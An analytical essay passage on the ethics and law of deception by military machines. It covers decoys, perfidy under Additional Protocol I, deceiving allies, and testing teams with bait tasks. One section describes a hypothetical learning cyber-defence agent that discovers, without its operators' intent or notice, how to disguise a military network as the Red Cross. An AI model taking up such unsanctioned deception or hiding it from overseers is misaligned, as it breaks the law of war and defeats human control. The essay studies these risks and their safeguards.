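Mattox tries to reconcile deception with Kant by asking whether everyone could adopt a rule that allows deceiving a wartime enemy if this brings a just peace sooner. He thinks they may be able to. Feints have been common for centuries and still work, because even commanders who know about feints must respond to some of them. If everyone faked surrender, by contrast, nobody would accept a surrender and the trick would stop working. But Kant also forbids treating people merely as means, and Mattox admits that it is difficult to view a deceived enemy in any other way and that critics might accuse him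 of bending Kant "to the point of breaking".

The philosopher W. D. Ross offers an easier way to justify ruses. In his theory, duties can outweigh one another, so a duty to end the war quickly could outweigh the duty to be truthful. Mattox thinks rule utilitarianism, which favours the rules that produce the best results overall, is probably easier still. Both arguments assume that the traditional ruses shorten wars, which Mattox supports by appealing to long experience. This is plausible for some ruses, but a successful deception could also prolong a war or help an aggressor win it. Mattox addresses the problem of the aggressor by permitting ruses only in just wars, but soldiers on both sides usually think their war is just.

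Arkin's main practical worry is how to keep deception in the setting it was designed for. He repeats this worry in a later version of the essay, *Ethics of Robotic Deception* (Technology and Society, 2018). There he writes that researchers still had no guidelines, though an initiative by the engineers' association IEEE was considering such questions.

### When nobody has judged the lie

The philosopher John Sullins raised a related problem in *Deception and Virtue in Robotic and Cyber Warfare* (2014). Military AI may have to learn deception to compete with people, who use it routinely. Its designers would then be giving machines a trait we condemn in each other.

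It isn't obvious that a decoy has a trait at all. Nobody would call a wooden tank dishonest, and an emitter that plays recordings is not very different. The worry applies better to a system that has learned a general skill of misleading observers. A human officer with that skill is supposed to use it only on the enemy and only on duty. Mattox insists on this restriction because he thinks any permission to deceive tends to spread to situations where it doesn't belong. A machine needs some equivalent restriction, and its designers have to supply it. (Whether such a machine would deceive its own operators is a separate question.)

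One could reply that it makes no difference to the enemy whether a person or a machine misled him. A learning system may learn to feint by trial and error without understanding what it is doing, so it seems odd to blame it. If its designers restricted it to lawful deceptions, perhaps nobody has done anything wrong.

That reply is persuasive about blame, but it overlooks that somebody has to judge whether a deception is acceptable. On Mattox's account, a deception is permissible only if it keeps faith with the enemy and serves the return of peace. An officer can judge this when the regiment picks the false breach point, but when a machine finds its own deception, possibly nobody has. A soldier may also refuse an order to fake a surrender, whereas training a system only to succeed gives it no reason to refuse. So it matters that the deceiver is a machine, because people have to decide beforehand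 which kinds of falsehood it may use.

### Articles 37 to 39

The law of armed conflict already distinguishes between kinds of deception. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, does this in three articles.

- **Article 37** bans killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. Perfidy means leading an adversary to believe that the law of armed conflict entitles him to protection, or obliges him to give it, and intending to betray that belief. The examples include pretending to surrender, to be wounded, to be a civilian, or to belong to the United Nations or a neutral state. The same article permits ruses of war, such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation.
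- **Article 38** bans improper use of the red cross and of other emblems and signals that the treaties establish. It also bans deliberate misuse of other protective signs, such as the flag of truce. Nobody has to suffer harm for a breach to occur.
- **Article 39** bans the use of neutral states' flags, insignia and uniforms in a conflict. It bans the use of the enemy's while attacking, or "to shield, favour, protect or impede military operations".

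Colonel Price's decoy is a ruse under these rules because an enemy officer who picks up the signals of a brigade headquarters doesn't think the law requires him to spare it. The US Army's 1956 manual on land warfare lists similar tricks as legitimate, including dummy vehicles, misleading radio messages and the use of small forces to simulate large ones. But if the vehicle transmitted the identification signal of a medical convoy, it would breach Article 38 even if it was unarmed.

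The United States signed the Protocol but has not ratified it. It is still bound by the Hague Regulations of 1907, which forbid killing or wounding enemies "treacherously" and improperly using the flag of truce, the enemy's insignia or the Red Cross badge. In 1987 Michael Matheson, a State Department lawyer, said the United States supported the principle against perfidy but not Article 39's ban on using enemy emblems and uniforms during military operations.

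The main disagreement therefore concerns movement before a fight. On the American view, a vehicle in enemy colours might lawfully drive up to an obstacle as long as it didn't attack while showing them. Britain and Lithuania have ratified the Protocol, so the same trip could be lawful for an American vehicle and unlawful for an allied one beside it.

In 2017, Eleftherios Chelioudakis examined whether deceptive AI machines challenged these rules and found the law flexible enough for the machines then available. Most of the harder cases involve machines that act more independently, or people who try to deceive the machines.

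### A weapon that plays dead

Suppose an autonomous weapon lies beside a road, apparently wrecked. Enemy soldiers come to study it or take parts, and it switches back on and kills them. On one reading of Article 37, this is perfidy because the weapon faked incapacitation. If the enemy sends a salvage robot instead, then on the same reading the weapon may destroy it, since the ban on perfidy covers only killing, injuring or capturing people.

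The conclusion about the robot seems right, but the one about the soldiers is doubtful. The example in Article 37 is incapacitation "by wounds or sickness", which are conditions of people. Soldiers have a legal duty to spare a wounded enemy, which an enemy who fakes a wound exploits, but they have no duty to spare a wrecked machine. The soldiers could have blown up the robot from a distance, and they came closer because they thought it was safe. Ambushes rely on the same mistake, and the 1956 manual lists "simulating quiet and inactivity" as a legitimate ruse.

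Other rules may still restrict such a weapon. A protocol that the United States has ratified regulates booby traps, which it defines as devices that kill or injure unexpectedly when someone approaches or disturbs an apparently harmless object. This weapon comes close to that definition, though lawyers could argue about whether a machine that selects when to attack is a trap. Either way, the weapon would have to distinguish civilians from soldiers before attacking, because the people who collect scrap from a battlefield are often civilians.

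A false surrender is a clearer case. A force commits perfidy if it announces that it is surrendering and then uses its machines to kill the soldiers who come to accept. A force that surrenders honestly has to make its machines stop fighting too, which could be difficult if jamming has cut the link to them. A machine that fights on may kill people who trusted the surrender. Its commander would not have intended to betray them, so the killing would probably not be perfidy, though he might still be responsible for sending out a machine that he couldn't stop.

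### Radio codes and painted markings

Armies recognise their own aircraft and vehicles partly by IFF, the coded radio signals that identify friend or foe. Mateusz Piątkowski, who has written about the marking of uncrewed aircraft, considers a false IFF signal a lawful ruse, but false physical markings unlawful and sometimes perfidious. A legal commentary on air and missile warfare also treats false military codes as lawful disinformation. This permission doesn't extend to civilian codes, so an armed drone that identifies itself as an airliner to get close and kill is feigning civilian status.

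This means that a drone may answer an enemy's radio query as if it were friendly, but may not attack with the enemy's emblem painted on its wing, even though both signals create the same false belief. The distinction comes from rules that lawyers developed for piloted aircraft, not for two groups of machines that identify each other with cameras and receivers.

There is some reason to treat false codes differently from false emblems. Each side protects its military codes and changes them because it expects the other to steal them. An emblem is easy to copy, so it is informative only if people obey the rule against copying it. This fits Mattox's account, in which false codes do not break faith because both sides expect them.

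Because the rule keeps markings truthful, it could give a force that can't trust radio replies a reason to send a few machines close enough to read the other side's. Those machines may be shot down on the way, and in poor light their cameras may misread the markings.

### Pretending to surrender to a robot

A soldier raises his hands in front of an armed robot, waits for it to lower its gun, and destroys it with a grenade. If a human enemy had accepted the surrender and died, this would be perfidy. Read literally, Article 37 doesn't forbid this trick against a robot, because the soldier destroys equipment and doesn't kill, injure or capture anyone. The same would hold if a person were operating the robot from a safe distance. A soldier could also pretend to be wounded to lure the robot closer.

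The soldier's freedom to deceive the robot has limits. If he waves a white flag, he may breach Article 38, which bans deliberate misuse of the flag of truce even if no one is hurt. The case also changes if the robot is guarding a squad and he uses the false surrender to get past it and kill them.

Lawyers disagree about whether deceiving a machine can count as perfidy when the victims are human. Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in international law, and Adriaan Wiese, who runs a defence technology company, mention the dispute in the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025). Some argue that the phrase "inviting the confidence of an adversary" applies only when a human is deceived. On that view, the soldier who kills the squad has not committed perfidy, since only the robot believed him.

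That would be a strange result. The squad relied on the robot to judge whether the man was a threat, so by deceiving it he deceived them. If the law excused him because he deceived them through a machine, an army would lose some of its legal protection every time it replaced a sentry with a robot. The text doesn't settle this, though, and a court might hesitate to convict someone on the broader reading.

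Even a false surrender in which only a robot is lost could lead to deaths later. Additional Protocol I also forbids attacks on anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, so a weapon that fights people has to recognise surrender, or at least stop firing and refer the decision to its commanders. If false surrenders to machines are lawful and become common, designers will want their machines to require stronger evidence of surrender, and soldiers who sincerely give up may die as a result. Mattox's point about good faith still applies, so the trick can be wrong even where Article 37 doesn't prohibit it.

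### A cyber-defence agent that poses as the Red Cross

Somebody might have planned the deception in all of these cases, but Kwik and Wiese describe one that nobody plans. Their example is an autonomous cyber-defence agent, a program that detects attacks on a military network and chooses how to respond. It uses reinforcement learning, which means it tries different actions and comes to prefer those that bring it closer to a set goal, such as fewer successful attacks.

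Kwik and Wiese think such an agent could discover that the Red Cross is protected. Past data might show that attackers hit Red Cross systems less often, or the agent might find some of the many web pages that explain the organisation's protected status. The agent could probably also exploit this protection, because cyber-defence agents commonly use decoys, including false systems that resemble somebody else's. It could make the military network look as if it belonged to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), and the agent's operators might not notice.

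A little arithmetic shows why the agent might prefer this. Suppose the network faces *N* attacks a month, and a share *q* of them come from attackers who obey the law and would spare the Red Cross. The disguise prevents *qN* attacks. If it costs the agent the equivalent of *c* attacks to maintain, the agent will adopt it whenever

*qN* > *c*.

Suppose law-abiding opponents are behind 60 percent of 1,000 attacks. Disguising the targets as Red Cross would prevent 600 of them. The disguise works best against the most law-abiding enemy. This calculation leaves out the main harm, which is that attackers who discover the trick may stop sparing the real Red Cross.

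Kwik and Wiese argue that this could happen, but they don't report that any agent has done it. How likely it is depends on the training. If an agent learns in a simulation where the attackers ignore the red cross, the disguise brings no benefit, so the agent has no reason to learn it. The risk is greater if the agent learns from records of real attacks, or can read about the law and reason from it.

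### Whether lack of intent is an excuse

The operators in this case did not want their network to pose as the Red Cross and did not foresee it. That would matter in deciding whether the deception was perfidy, which requires an intent to betray. Perfidy also requires a victim, and an agent that only defends a network may never harm anyone.

The ban on misusing the emblem, by contrast, is absolute according to Kwik and Wiese's initial assessment, so the operators' ignorance doesn't prevent a breach. They rely on Michael Bothe and colleagues, who write in a commentary that any improper use in armed conflict breaches Article 38 "whether or not deception was consummated".

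That phrase is about results, so it establishes that a disguise can be unlawful even if it fools nobody, but not quite that a disguise can be unlawful when nobody meant to use it. The wording of Article 38 gives Kwik and Wiese better support. It requires misuse of the flag of truce to be deliberate, so the drafters evidently knew how to make intent a condition, but they did not do so for the red cross.

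Even if the state is in breach, the operators may not be criminals. Perfidious use of the emblem is a grave breach, the Protocol's term for the most serious violations, only if the person acted wilfully and caused death or serious injury. So a state might have to stop the practice and be held responsible for it even if nobody is tried.

Kwik and Wiese think an agent may make a military network look civilian if it is purely defending itself, since this resembles camouflage and Article 37 bans feigned civilian status mainly as a way to kill, injure or capture. Whether the agent may copy the enemy's network depends on the point about Article 39 on which the United States and its allies disagree. They think it doesn't matter whether the disguise fools a human analyst or another program, because the misuse itself is the violation.

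It is also unclear what counts as an emblem on a computer network. A false website that displays a red cross is a fairly easy case, but a domain name, internet address or line of metadata that points to the ICRC is harder, because the treaties' drafters had physical objects in mind.

### Limits on training and a digital emblem

Kwik and Wiese propose giving the agent additional supervised training that would rule out certain domains, signs and addresses. The agent could still invent other defences. They warn that combining the two kinds of training is technically difficult when an agent has very many possible actions and situations to consider.

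If designers only subtract a penalty *p* when the agent uses the emblem, the agent will still adopt the disguise whenever *qN* exceeds *c* + *p*, which could happen in a heavy attack. An absolute prohibition requires a fixed limit that applies no matter how many attacks the disguise would prevent. A list of forbidden identities is easy to check, but it will not cover disguises that nobody thought to include.

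Their other proposal, for the protected organisations, is the ICRC's Authenticated Digital Emblem, which uses certificates to prove that a system has protected status. It was recently part of an exercise at NATO's cyber-defence centre. Kwik and Wiese think an agent would be extremely unlikely to fake such a certificate. This seems a promising way to keep the emblem trustworthy, but it works only if attackers check for certificates. An ordinary picture of a red cross on a military network's website could still fool anyone who doesn't check.

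### Some facts must stay readable to the enemy

An army may hide its plans from the enemy, but it has good reason to make protected people and objects easy to recognise. Friend and enemy both need to know that a vehicle is an ambulance, so the conflict between legibility and deception does not arise. The law also keeps the protective sign informative by forbidding anyone else to use it.

A planner could treat this as a limit on the beliefs it may encourage. In the method of Kulkarni and colleagues, the planner tries to keep the enemy unsure which of several possible goals is the real one. It could lawfully keep the enemy unsure whether the breach will come in the north or the south, but it could not lawfully mark the mine-clearing vehicle as an ambulance to suggest a third possibility. The published method has no such limit, though a programmer could add a rule to discard any plan that uses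 a protected sign.

Protected status now has to be readable to machines as well as people. A weapon that detects only heat may miss a red cross that a pilot would recognise, and a system trained only to find vehicles won't recognise a soldier's raised hands as surrender. The ICRC's digital emblem addresses one version of this problem. There is no comparable machine-readable signal for surrender, although both sides would benefit from agreeing on one before fighting.

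### Inspecting deceptions that a machine has learned

A commander also can't tell from a record of success whether a deception was lawful, because that depends mainly on what it led the enemy to believe. If an agent reports that attacks fell by 60 percent, it might have used an ordinary decoy, which is a lawful ruse, or the Red Cross emblem, which would be a violation. The commander needs to know what false belief the agent was trying to create, or at least what signals it sent and what a reasonable enemy would have taken them to mean.

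How much explanation an inspector needs depends on the kind of deception. A log may be enough for disguises. An inspector who reads that a network displayed a red cross can stop it without knowing why the agent chose to display one. Behaviour is harder to judge. A log of a robot's motors may show that it lay still for an hour and then opened fire, but the robot could have been saving power, waiting in ambush or imitating a wreck. The case for explainability is therefore stronger here than in Wood's examples, in which people mainly needed to know when to rely on the machine. A handler who is familiar with a robot might notice that it is deceiving somebody, but he wouldn't necessarily know what the enemy believes.

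Much of this inspection has to happen before the machine goes into action because a cyber-defence agent, for example, may change a network's identity faster than an officer could read a request for approval. The army could test the agent against simulated enemies who respect the red cross, so that misusing the emblem would give the agent an advantage, and see what it learns to do. Such a test may miss deceptions that appear only in new conditions, so the army would also have to keep records and check them during operations.

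### The UN talks after November 2026

A treaty could make this kind of inspection compulsory. States have discussed rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also includes the protocol on booby traps. The expert group's working draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, would have allowed the use of lethal autonomous weapons only in accordance with the law of war, including its rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. It also contained a provision on "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

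The group adopted its final report on September 4, 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were cut from the text, and that Russia, the United States and other states weakened it by insisting on changes. Human Rights Watch is not neutral, since it campaigns for a binding treaty, but it also credits the report with affirming that human control and judgement are necessary for compliance with international law.

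References to design and development disappeared as well. This may matter more for learned deception than the loss of the word "explainability", because almost all the remedies that Kwik and Wiese propose for armies concern training and design. A rule that covers only use would forbid an army to deploy a perfidious weapon, but might not require anyone to check during development whether the weapon had learned to be perfidious.

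The review conference in November did not restore these requirements. States agreed to develop an instrument within two years but did not decide whether it would be legally binding (Reuters, *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028*, 2026). Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The expert group will recommend the instrument's legal form, and a binding protocol is still possible (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a result. A detailed duty to inspect learned behaviour therefore looks unlikely by 2028.

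The ICRC wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons. In AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), it contrasts such weapons with a bullet, which has a predictable trajectory. The ban would be compatible with ruses if it required only that a weapon's own users can foresee what it will do, because a decoy can surprise the enemy while doing exactly what its commander expects. A rule that required weapons to be predictable to everyone would outlaw much ordinary deception, so the negotiators would have to make clear which rule they meant.

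Even a strong treaty on lethal autonomous weapons would leave out many deceptive machines. The regiment's decoy carries no gun, and the agent that poses as the Red Cross only defends a network. Neither selects and attacks targets, so Articles 37 to 39 would still govern their use, or the older Hague rules where a state has not accepted the Protocol.

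## Allies and troops who are not cleared to know

Articles 37 to 39 limit the false beliefs that an army may create in an enemy. They do little for the allied company at the obstacle, which may mistake the decoy in the north for a real headquarters and act on that belief. Nobody meant to fool the company, but it hears the same transmitter as the enemy and is not cleared to know what the transmitter is for.

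### Why armies don't tell their friends

Every extra person who knows about a deception can expose it. Suppose each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so, through a careless remark or a captured notebook. If *n* people know, the chance of exposure is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 2 percent for 20 planners and 63 percent for 1,000 people, about the number at the regiment's exercise in Lithuania. The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, and real leaks aren't independent, but the risk rises fast as an army briefs more people.

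A commander also has a reason to withhold a plan from an ally he trusts completely, because the ally's behaviour can give it away. If an allied company knows that no breach will come in the north, it will probably keep its ambulances and ammunition in the south, where an enemy drone may notice them. If it doesn't know, it will act as though the northern breach were real. *Joint Publication 3-13.4*, a US Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine manual on military deception, advises planners that most of the signs an enemy sees should be genuine, and that activity which would have happened anyway can help if it fits the story. An allied company's move north in good faith would be one of these genuine signs.

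States also hide what their machines can do. Lin-Greenberg (2020) notes in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* that partners are often reluctant to share operational and intelligence information, and argues that AI makes this reluctance more damaging because AI systems need so much data. For example, the regiment might have to give an ally recordings of the decoy's signals so that the ally's software can learn that the vehicle is friendly. Anyone who had those recordings could tell the decoy from a real headquarters.

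### What US doctrine requires

The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell planners to apply strict need-to-know criteria to each part of a deception. Only a few people see the whole plan and the others learn the portion that concerns them, so partial disclosure is already normal inside a headquarters. The U.S. Army's *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019) adds access rosters, which list the people who are allowed to know. The Army had previously relied on joint publications because deception tactics were traditionally classified, according to *Combined Arms Center releases new Army-specific military deception doctrine* (Marcec, 2019).

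Both manuals contain safeguards for friendly forces. Planners have to check a deception for conflicts with what other units and partner nations are doing in the same area. When partners take part, a foreign disclosure officer helps decide what they may learn. Planners should also avoid damaging relations with the host nation's military authorities. The U.S. Army normally requires approval from two levels up for a tactical deception like the regiment's. A designated team watches how the deception affects friendly and partner forces as well as the enemy.

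As another safeguard, staffs must identify and isolate the false information that their own deception generates, so that their commander doesn't take it for fact. This protects the American commander better than it protects an ally, because if an allied intelligence officer marks a fake headquarters on his map, the American staff can't have it removed without giving him a reason.

Doctrine is firmer about civilians at home. The Joint Chiefs of Staff forbid deception activities that target or mislead Congress, the American public or the American news media. A Marine Corps official describes "strict, strict guidelines" for keeping deceptive messages away from the US population in *After a Decade, the Marine Corps Releases New Deception Doctrine* (2024). The joint ban doesn't mention allied soldiers, so an American newspaper reader has a more explicit protection against the decoy than a Lithuanian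 sentry does. (A separate policy instruction governs what multinational personnel may learn, and it may protect them further.)

These safeguards work best when the staff knows in advance which signals will be false. If the vehicle picks its own recordings, it has to report each choice quickly enough for the staff to isolate the results, and jamming may prevent that.

### Silence, an uncorrected mistake and a rigged drone

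An army can keep an ally ignorant in several ways, and some are much easier to defend than others.

The mildest way to keep a secret from an ally is to say nothing about it. For example, a regiment might ask an allied company to stay out of an area in the north without giving a reason. The company knows it hasn't been told the reason, and it can ask.

The regiment could also let the company draw a false conclusion. The company picks up the decoy's transmissions, reports that a brigade headquarters has arrived, and begins to move its reserves north. The American staff sees the report, recognizes the mistake, and doesn't correct it. Although the signals were meant for the enemy, the staff now shares responsibility for what follows. A commander who welcomes the move because it makes the decoy more convincing goes further and uses the company as part of the deception.

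Finally, the regiment could design a system specifically to mislead its ally. For example, it could lend the company a surveillance drone whose screen shows that the camera is off while the camera keeps recording the company's positions for the Americans.

### When a hidden capacity is a betrayal

Danaher's *Robot Betrayal* offers a way to judge these acts. He argues that a robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that violates the expectations people attach to such signals, and this serves some further end, its own or that of someone behind it. He distinguishes deception about the outside world, deception that suggests a capacity the robot lacks, and deception that conceals a capacity it has. His example of the last kind is a robot that turns its eyes away from someone while a hidden camera keeps recording.

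The decoy's transmissions are robotic deception on this definition, because they suggest that a vehicle is a headquarters. Silence about the decoy is not, because no machine sends the ally a misleading signal. Danaher argues that a robot that seems to have something it lacks usually isn't deceptive, because consistent behaviour is the best evidence anyone has about another's abilities or feelings. But he makes an exception for signals that conflict with the rest of a robot's behaviour, as the decoy's do when it transmits like a headquarters but has no staff, tents or traffic.

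The rigged drone hides a capacity. Danaher considers this the most serious kind of robotic deception because it can amount to betrayal. He draws on the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin and thick relations. A thin relation, such as a purchase, carries limited duties that a contract can set out, while a thick relation, such as a friendship, is held together by shared history and a sense of belonging and carries a duty of loyalty. Someone betrayed in a thick relation has good reason to reconsider what it ever meant. Hiding a capacity in a thin relation may still be wrong or break a contract, but it is not betrayal.

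Danaher writes mainly about companion robots, so applying his account to soldiers takes some care. He suggests that autonomous vehicles may never form thick relations with people, and a sentry who meets the decoy once has formed none with it, so if anyone betrays the sentry, it is the regiment rather than the decoy. This fits what Danaher calls the Cyrano de Bergerac question, which is whose motives the robot's signals really serve. He names it after the play in which one man woos a woman with letters another man writes.

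It is less clear whether allies have a thick relation. Lin-Greenberg contrasts treaty alliances, which bring obligations and a sense of trust, with looser coalitions formed for a single purpose. But a treaty can't be enough to make a relation thick, because a commercial contract is a formal agreement too. Two companies of allied soldiers that have trained together for months and depend on each other under fire seem closer to Margalit's description than their governments are.

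If the relation is thick, the rigged drone is a betrayal, and the company would have good reason to doubt that the Americans had ever treated it as a partner. Silence usually isn't a betrayal, because soldiers expect their allies to keep secrets and keep some themselves. It could become one if the regiment withheld something that put the company's lives at risk, since loyalty includes protecting each other's interests.

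How serious it is to leave troops with a mistaken belief depends on the harm that results. A company that spends an hour reporting a headquarters that doesn't exist may laugh about it later. But if a staff officer watches the company move north and does nothing, and shelling drawn by the decoy headquarters then kills some of its soldiers, the survivors could reasonably call that betrayal.

An army might argue that the decoy saves more lives than it endangers, including allied lives. That can be true, and Danaher doesn't treat loyalty as absolute, although he thinks it is harder to override than an ordinary duty. He also accepts that a robot may sometimes deceive outsiders on behalf of the people it is close to. The regiment could therefore claim that its own soldiers are insiders and the allied company's are outsiders, but then it can't easily expect the company to take an insider's risks.

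### Bait tasks for a team's own members

Some researchers design systems to deceive friends. *DASH* (Wan, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a surveillance team made up of several uncrewed ground vehicles, an AI agent, a human analyst and a command centre. The vehicles photograph objects, the agent classifies the images, and the analyst helps when the agent is unsure. The team pools what it knows in a shared picture of the mission. An enemy may have hacked a vehicle, planted a hidden fault in the agent or manipulated the analyst.

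To find out, the command centre mixes in bait tasks, which look like ordinary work but have answers it already knows. It sends a vehicle to photograph an object placed for the test, gives the agent a simulated false detection, or shows the analyst an image that others have already checked. If a member fails, the command centre reinstalls the vehicle's software, retrains the agent or replaces the analyst.

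The timing of most tests depends on a trust score. If a member has done *n* tasks and agreed with the consensus on *c* of them, its score at time *t* is

(*c* + 10) / (*n* + 10) × *e*^(−0.001*t*).

A score below 0.3 triggers a bait task, and passing it restores full trust. In the published procedure *t* rises by one with each task, so one can calculate how many tasks it takes for a traitor's score to fall that low. A member that always disagrees with the consensus falls below 0.3 after 23 tasks. One that disagrees half the time takes about 530, and one that never disagrees takes 1,204. The score is therefore slow to expose an occasional liar, although the analyst also faces periodic tests whatever the score.

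Wan and colleagues simulated each of four versions of the team 100 times. At the highest rate of attack, a version with no trust scores, shared picture or defences succeeded in fewer than 10 percent of its missions. The paper reports the full system's success rate under heavy attack inconsistently, as about 80 percent in the abstract, 70 in the results and 60 in the conclusion. It is more useful to compare the full system with a team that had the shared picture and the defences but no bait tasks. When the researchers made all the members easier to compromise, the team with bait tasks succeeded more than 80 percent of the time and the team without them about 60 percent. The full system needed 20 to 30 percent more resources to run than the others.

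According to the paper, the team without bait tasks repaired or replaced any member as soon as its score fell below the threshold, while the full system tested the member first. Testing first should avoid unnecessary repairs, but it isn't obvious why it would leave fewer compromised members.

No real vehicles or people took part, so the study can't show how an analyst would react on learning that some of the work was fake. A failed test may also be an honest mistake. Suppose that 5 analysts in 100 are compromised and always fail, while the loyal ones misjudge 5 percent of the test images. One round of tests would then remove about 5 traitors and 5 loyal analysts. (These figures are invented, and testing only analysts with low scores would improve the ratio.)

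Giving analysts bait tasks need not betray their trust. Airport security staff know that their X-ray machines sometimes insert pictures of weapons to test them, and an analyst who had agreed to similar tests would not expect every task to be real. Wan and colleagues leave the ethics, including the effect on trust, to future work. The allied company at the obstacle is in a worse position than such an analyst, because it hasn't agreed to be deceived and the false signals aren't meant to test it.

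### Friendly fire without any secret plan

Friendly forces can fail to identify each other even when they all want to be recognised. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an enemy missile. The battery sent an identification query and received no friendly reply. A British board of inquiry concluded that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Automation contributed to the error because they relied on the software's classification, but no deception plan was involved.

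In April 1994 two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. All 26 people on board died, including British, French and Turkish officers. The fighter pilots flew past the helicopters and mistook them for Iraqi ones. The helicopters were transmitting the wrong identification code for that zone, apparently because nobody had told their crews the right one. One part of a coalition lacked a fact that another part had, a situation that need-to-know rules create on purpose. In this case, though, nobody was hiding the helicopters, and no autonomous system chose the targets.

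These cases suggest that the ordinary margin for error is small and that some deceptions would make it smaller, though they don't show how often deception leads to friendly fire. The greatest danger probably comes from a machine that the enemy mistakes for one of its own. An ally who reads the same signals will also take it for an enemy and may shoot. He may also hold his fire the next time he sees a real enemy vehicle, because the last one turned out to be friendly.

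### Allied machines that disagree

*Lessons in Learning* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, opens with a fictional scenario set in 2035. A surveillance drone spots what looks like an enemy tank, and a commander sends two loitering munitions (drones that search for a target and then crash into it) from different manufacturers. One classifies the vehicle as an enemy tank and the other as a friendly personnel carrier, each with high confidence. Jamming stops them from contacting a person, and their batteries are running low.

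The munitions need a rule for such cases, but each obvious rule makes one kind of error more common. Suppose each munition mistakes a friendly vehicle for an enemy 10 percent of the time and fails to recognise a real enemy 20 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. If either munition can order a strike, they will hit 19 percent of friendly vehicles and 96 percent of enemy ones. If both must agree, they will hit 1 percent of friendly vehicles but only 64 percent of enemy ones.

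Secrecy could make this worse. If the carrier is an American machine that imitates an enemy vehicle, the American munition may be programmed to recognize its signature while the allied one is not. The two munitions would then identify the carrier differently because their owners had given them different data, and better sensors on the allied munition might not help. If both munitions were allied, they would probably make the same mistake, so requiring their identifications to match would not protect anyone.

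CNAS recommends behavioural standards for machines, similar to the shared procedures that trained soldiers follow. Existing standards mostly cover how machines communicate. The new ones would cover how they act around each other, such as automatically keeping out of each other's line of fire. The report also calls on the US services to jointly test the systems they expect to use together. Both ideas seem sensible for hazards that designers can discuss openly, but a deceptive mode that only one ally knows about is unlikely to appear in a joint test.

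Hidden capabilities can also waste allied effort. An ally who doesn't know that the regiment can clear mines with uncrewed vehicles may send his own engineers to do it. Coalitions divide the work by what they think each member can do. Lin-Greenberg recalls that in the Kosovo air war of 1999, many NATO members had few precision-guided weapons, so a small number of allies had to do most of the bombing. The allies could plan around that shortage, which was real, but they can't plan around a capability that nobody has told them about.

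The damage to trust may last longest. Lin-Greenberg expects AI to speed up combat, leaving allies less time to agree, and expects adversaries to use it to spread false information that sets allies against each other. He bases this forecast on theories of alliance politics and doesn't measure the effect. But a discovered deception would help such an adversary. If the regiment sends a genuine request for help a week after the company learns about the decoy, the enemy only has to suggest that the request is another trick.

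### Safety information without the purpose

The regiment can brief only the company commander, rather than the whole company or no one. Suppose that exposure of the plan would cause 40 casualties, and that an uninformed company has a 20 percent chance of moving into the shelled area and losing 30 soldiers. Telling no one then leads to 6 casualties on average. Briefing all 100 members of the company, each with the 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the plan, leads to about 4. Briefing only the commander leads to 0.04, provided that he can keep his soldiers away without explaining why. These numbers are invented too, but they show why briefing one well-placed person can be better than briefing a whole company.

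Sometimes even the commander can't get a clearance. The regiment could then tell the company only what it needs to know to stay safe: where the vehicle will be, what it will not attack and how to stop it. A sentry who knew this would be less likely to assume that a driverless vehicle had malfunctioned or was an enemy trick.

The notice has to be honest as well as accurate. If it described the decoy as "a communications vehicle", the description would be true, but the company would still conclude that a headquarters was nearby. Danaher reports that other writers on robot ethics call this paltering, distracting someone with an irrelevant truth, and count it as deception. A notice that openly leaves out the purpose is better because it doesn't lead the company to a false belief.

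Safety information should also reach every friend who might be in danger, including those the regiment trusts least. The DASH system instead sends a member full information with a probability equal to that member's trust score, so a vehicle with a score of 0.4 misses full updates 60 percent of the time. This may be reasonable for protecting mission secrets, but an ally under suspicion may still be in front of the vehicle and need the safety information.

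A safety notice doesn't prevent wasted effort. The company could keep a safe distance from the vehicle and still move its reserves north to support the imaginary headquarters. To prevent this, the regiment would have to add an order such as "commit no reserves without asking us first", which would also hint at the deception.

### What the notice gives away

The location is also a hint. Suppose the company thinks the real breach is equally likely to come in the north or the south, and that headquarters issue such notices for 80 percent of decoys and 20 percent of real breaches. A notice about the north then raises the probability that the northern breach is fake from 50 to 80 percent. An enemy who intercepts the notice can infer the same. The regiment could avoid this by issuing the same notice for both places, which would be truthful if uncrewed vehicles were also clearing the mines in the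 south. Allied units would then have to keep clear of more ground.

Telling allies what a machine will not attack is safe only while the enemy doesn't find out. If an armed vehicle spares anything that transmits a certain code, the enemy will want to copy the code, and imitating a military code is probably a lawful ruse. So the code has to change often, but each change endangers any ally who doesn't hear about it, as the Black Hawk crews apparently didn't.

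The means of stopping the vehicle is the most dangerous part to lose, because an enemy with a captured allied radio could halt a mine-clearing vehicle in the middle of the real breach. Designers could limit the damage with a stop command that works for only a few hours, at short range and on one vehicle, but jamming could block it. A switch on the vehicle would still work, but to use it on a decoy, a soldier would have to walk up to a vehicle meant to attract fire.

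The company may also work out the purpose for itself. Soldiers who hear a headquarters transmitting loudly from an area where they know there is only a driverless vehicle will probably guess that the vehicle is a decoy. They would then know the secret without having been told to protect it, and might discuss it over an open radio. If the regiment gives them enough information to stay safe, it should assume that they will guess the rest, and should ask them to keep quiet about whatever they see in the north.

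## Whether a machine built to deceive stays honest with its own side

The regiment may withhold information about the deception from an allied company, but it doesn't want the decoy vehicle to mislead its own commander. If the vehicle chooses its own deceptions, the commander may depend on its reports.

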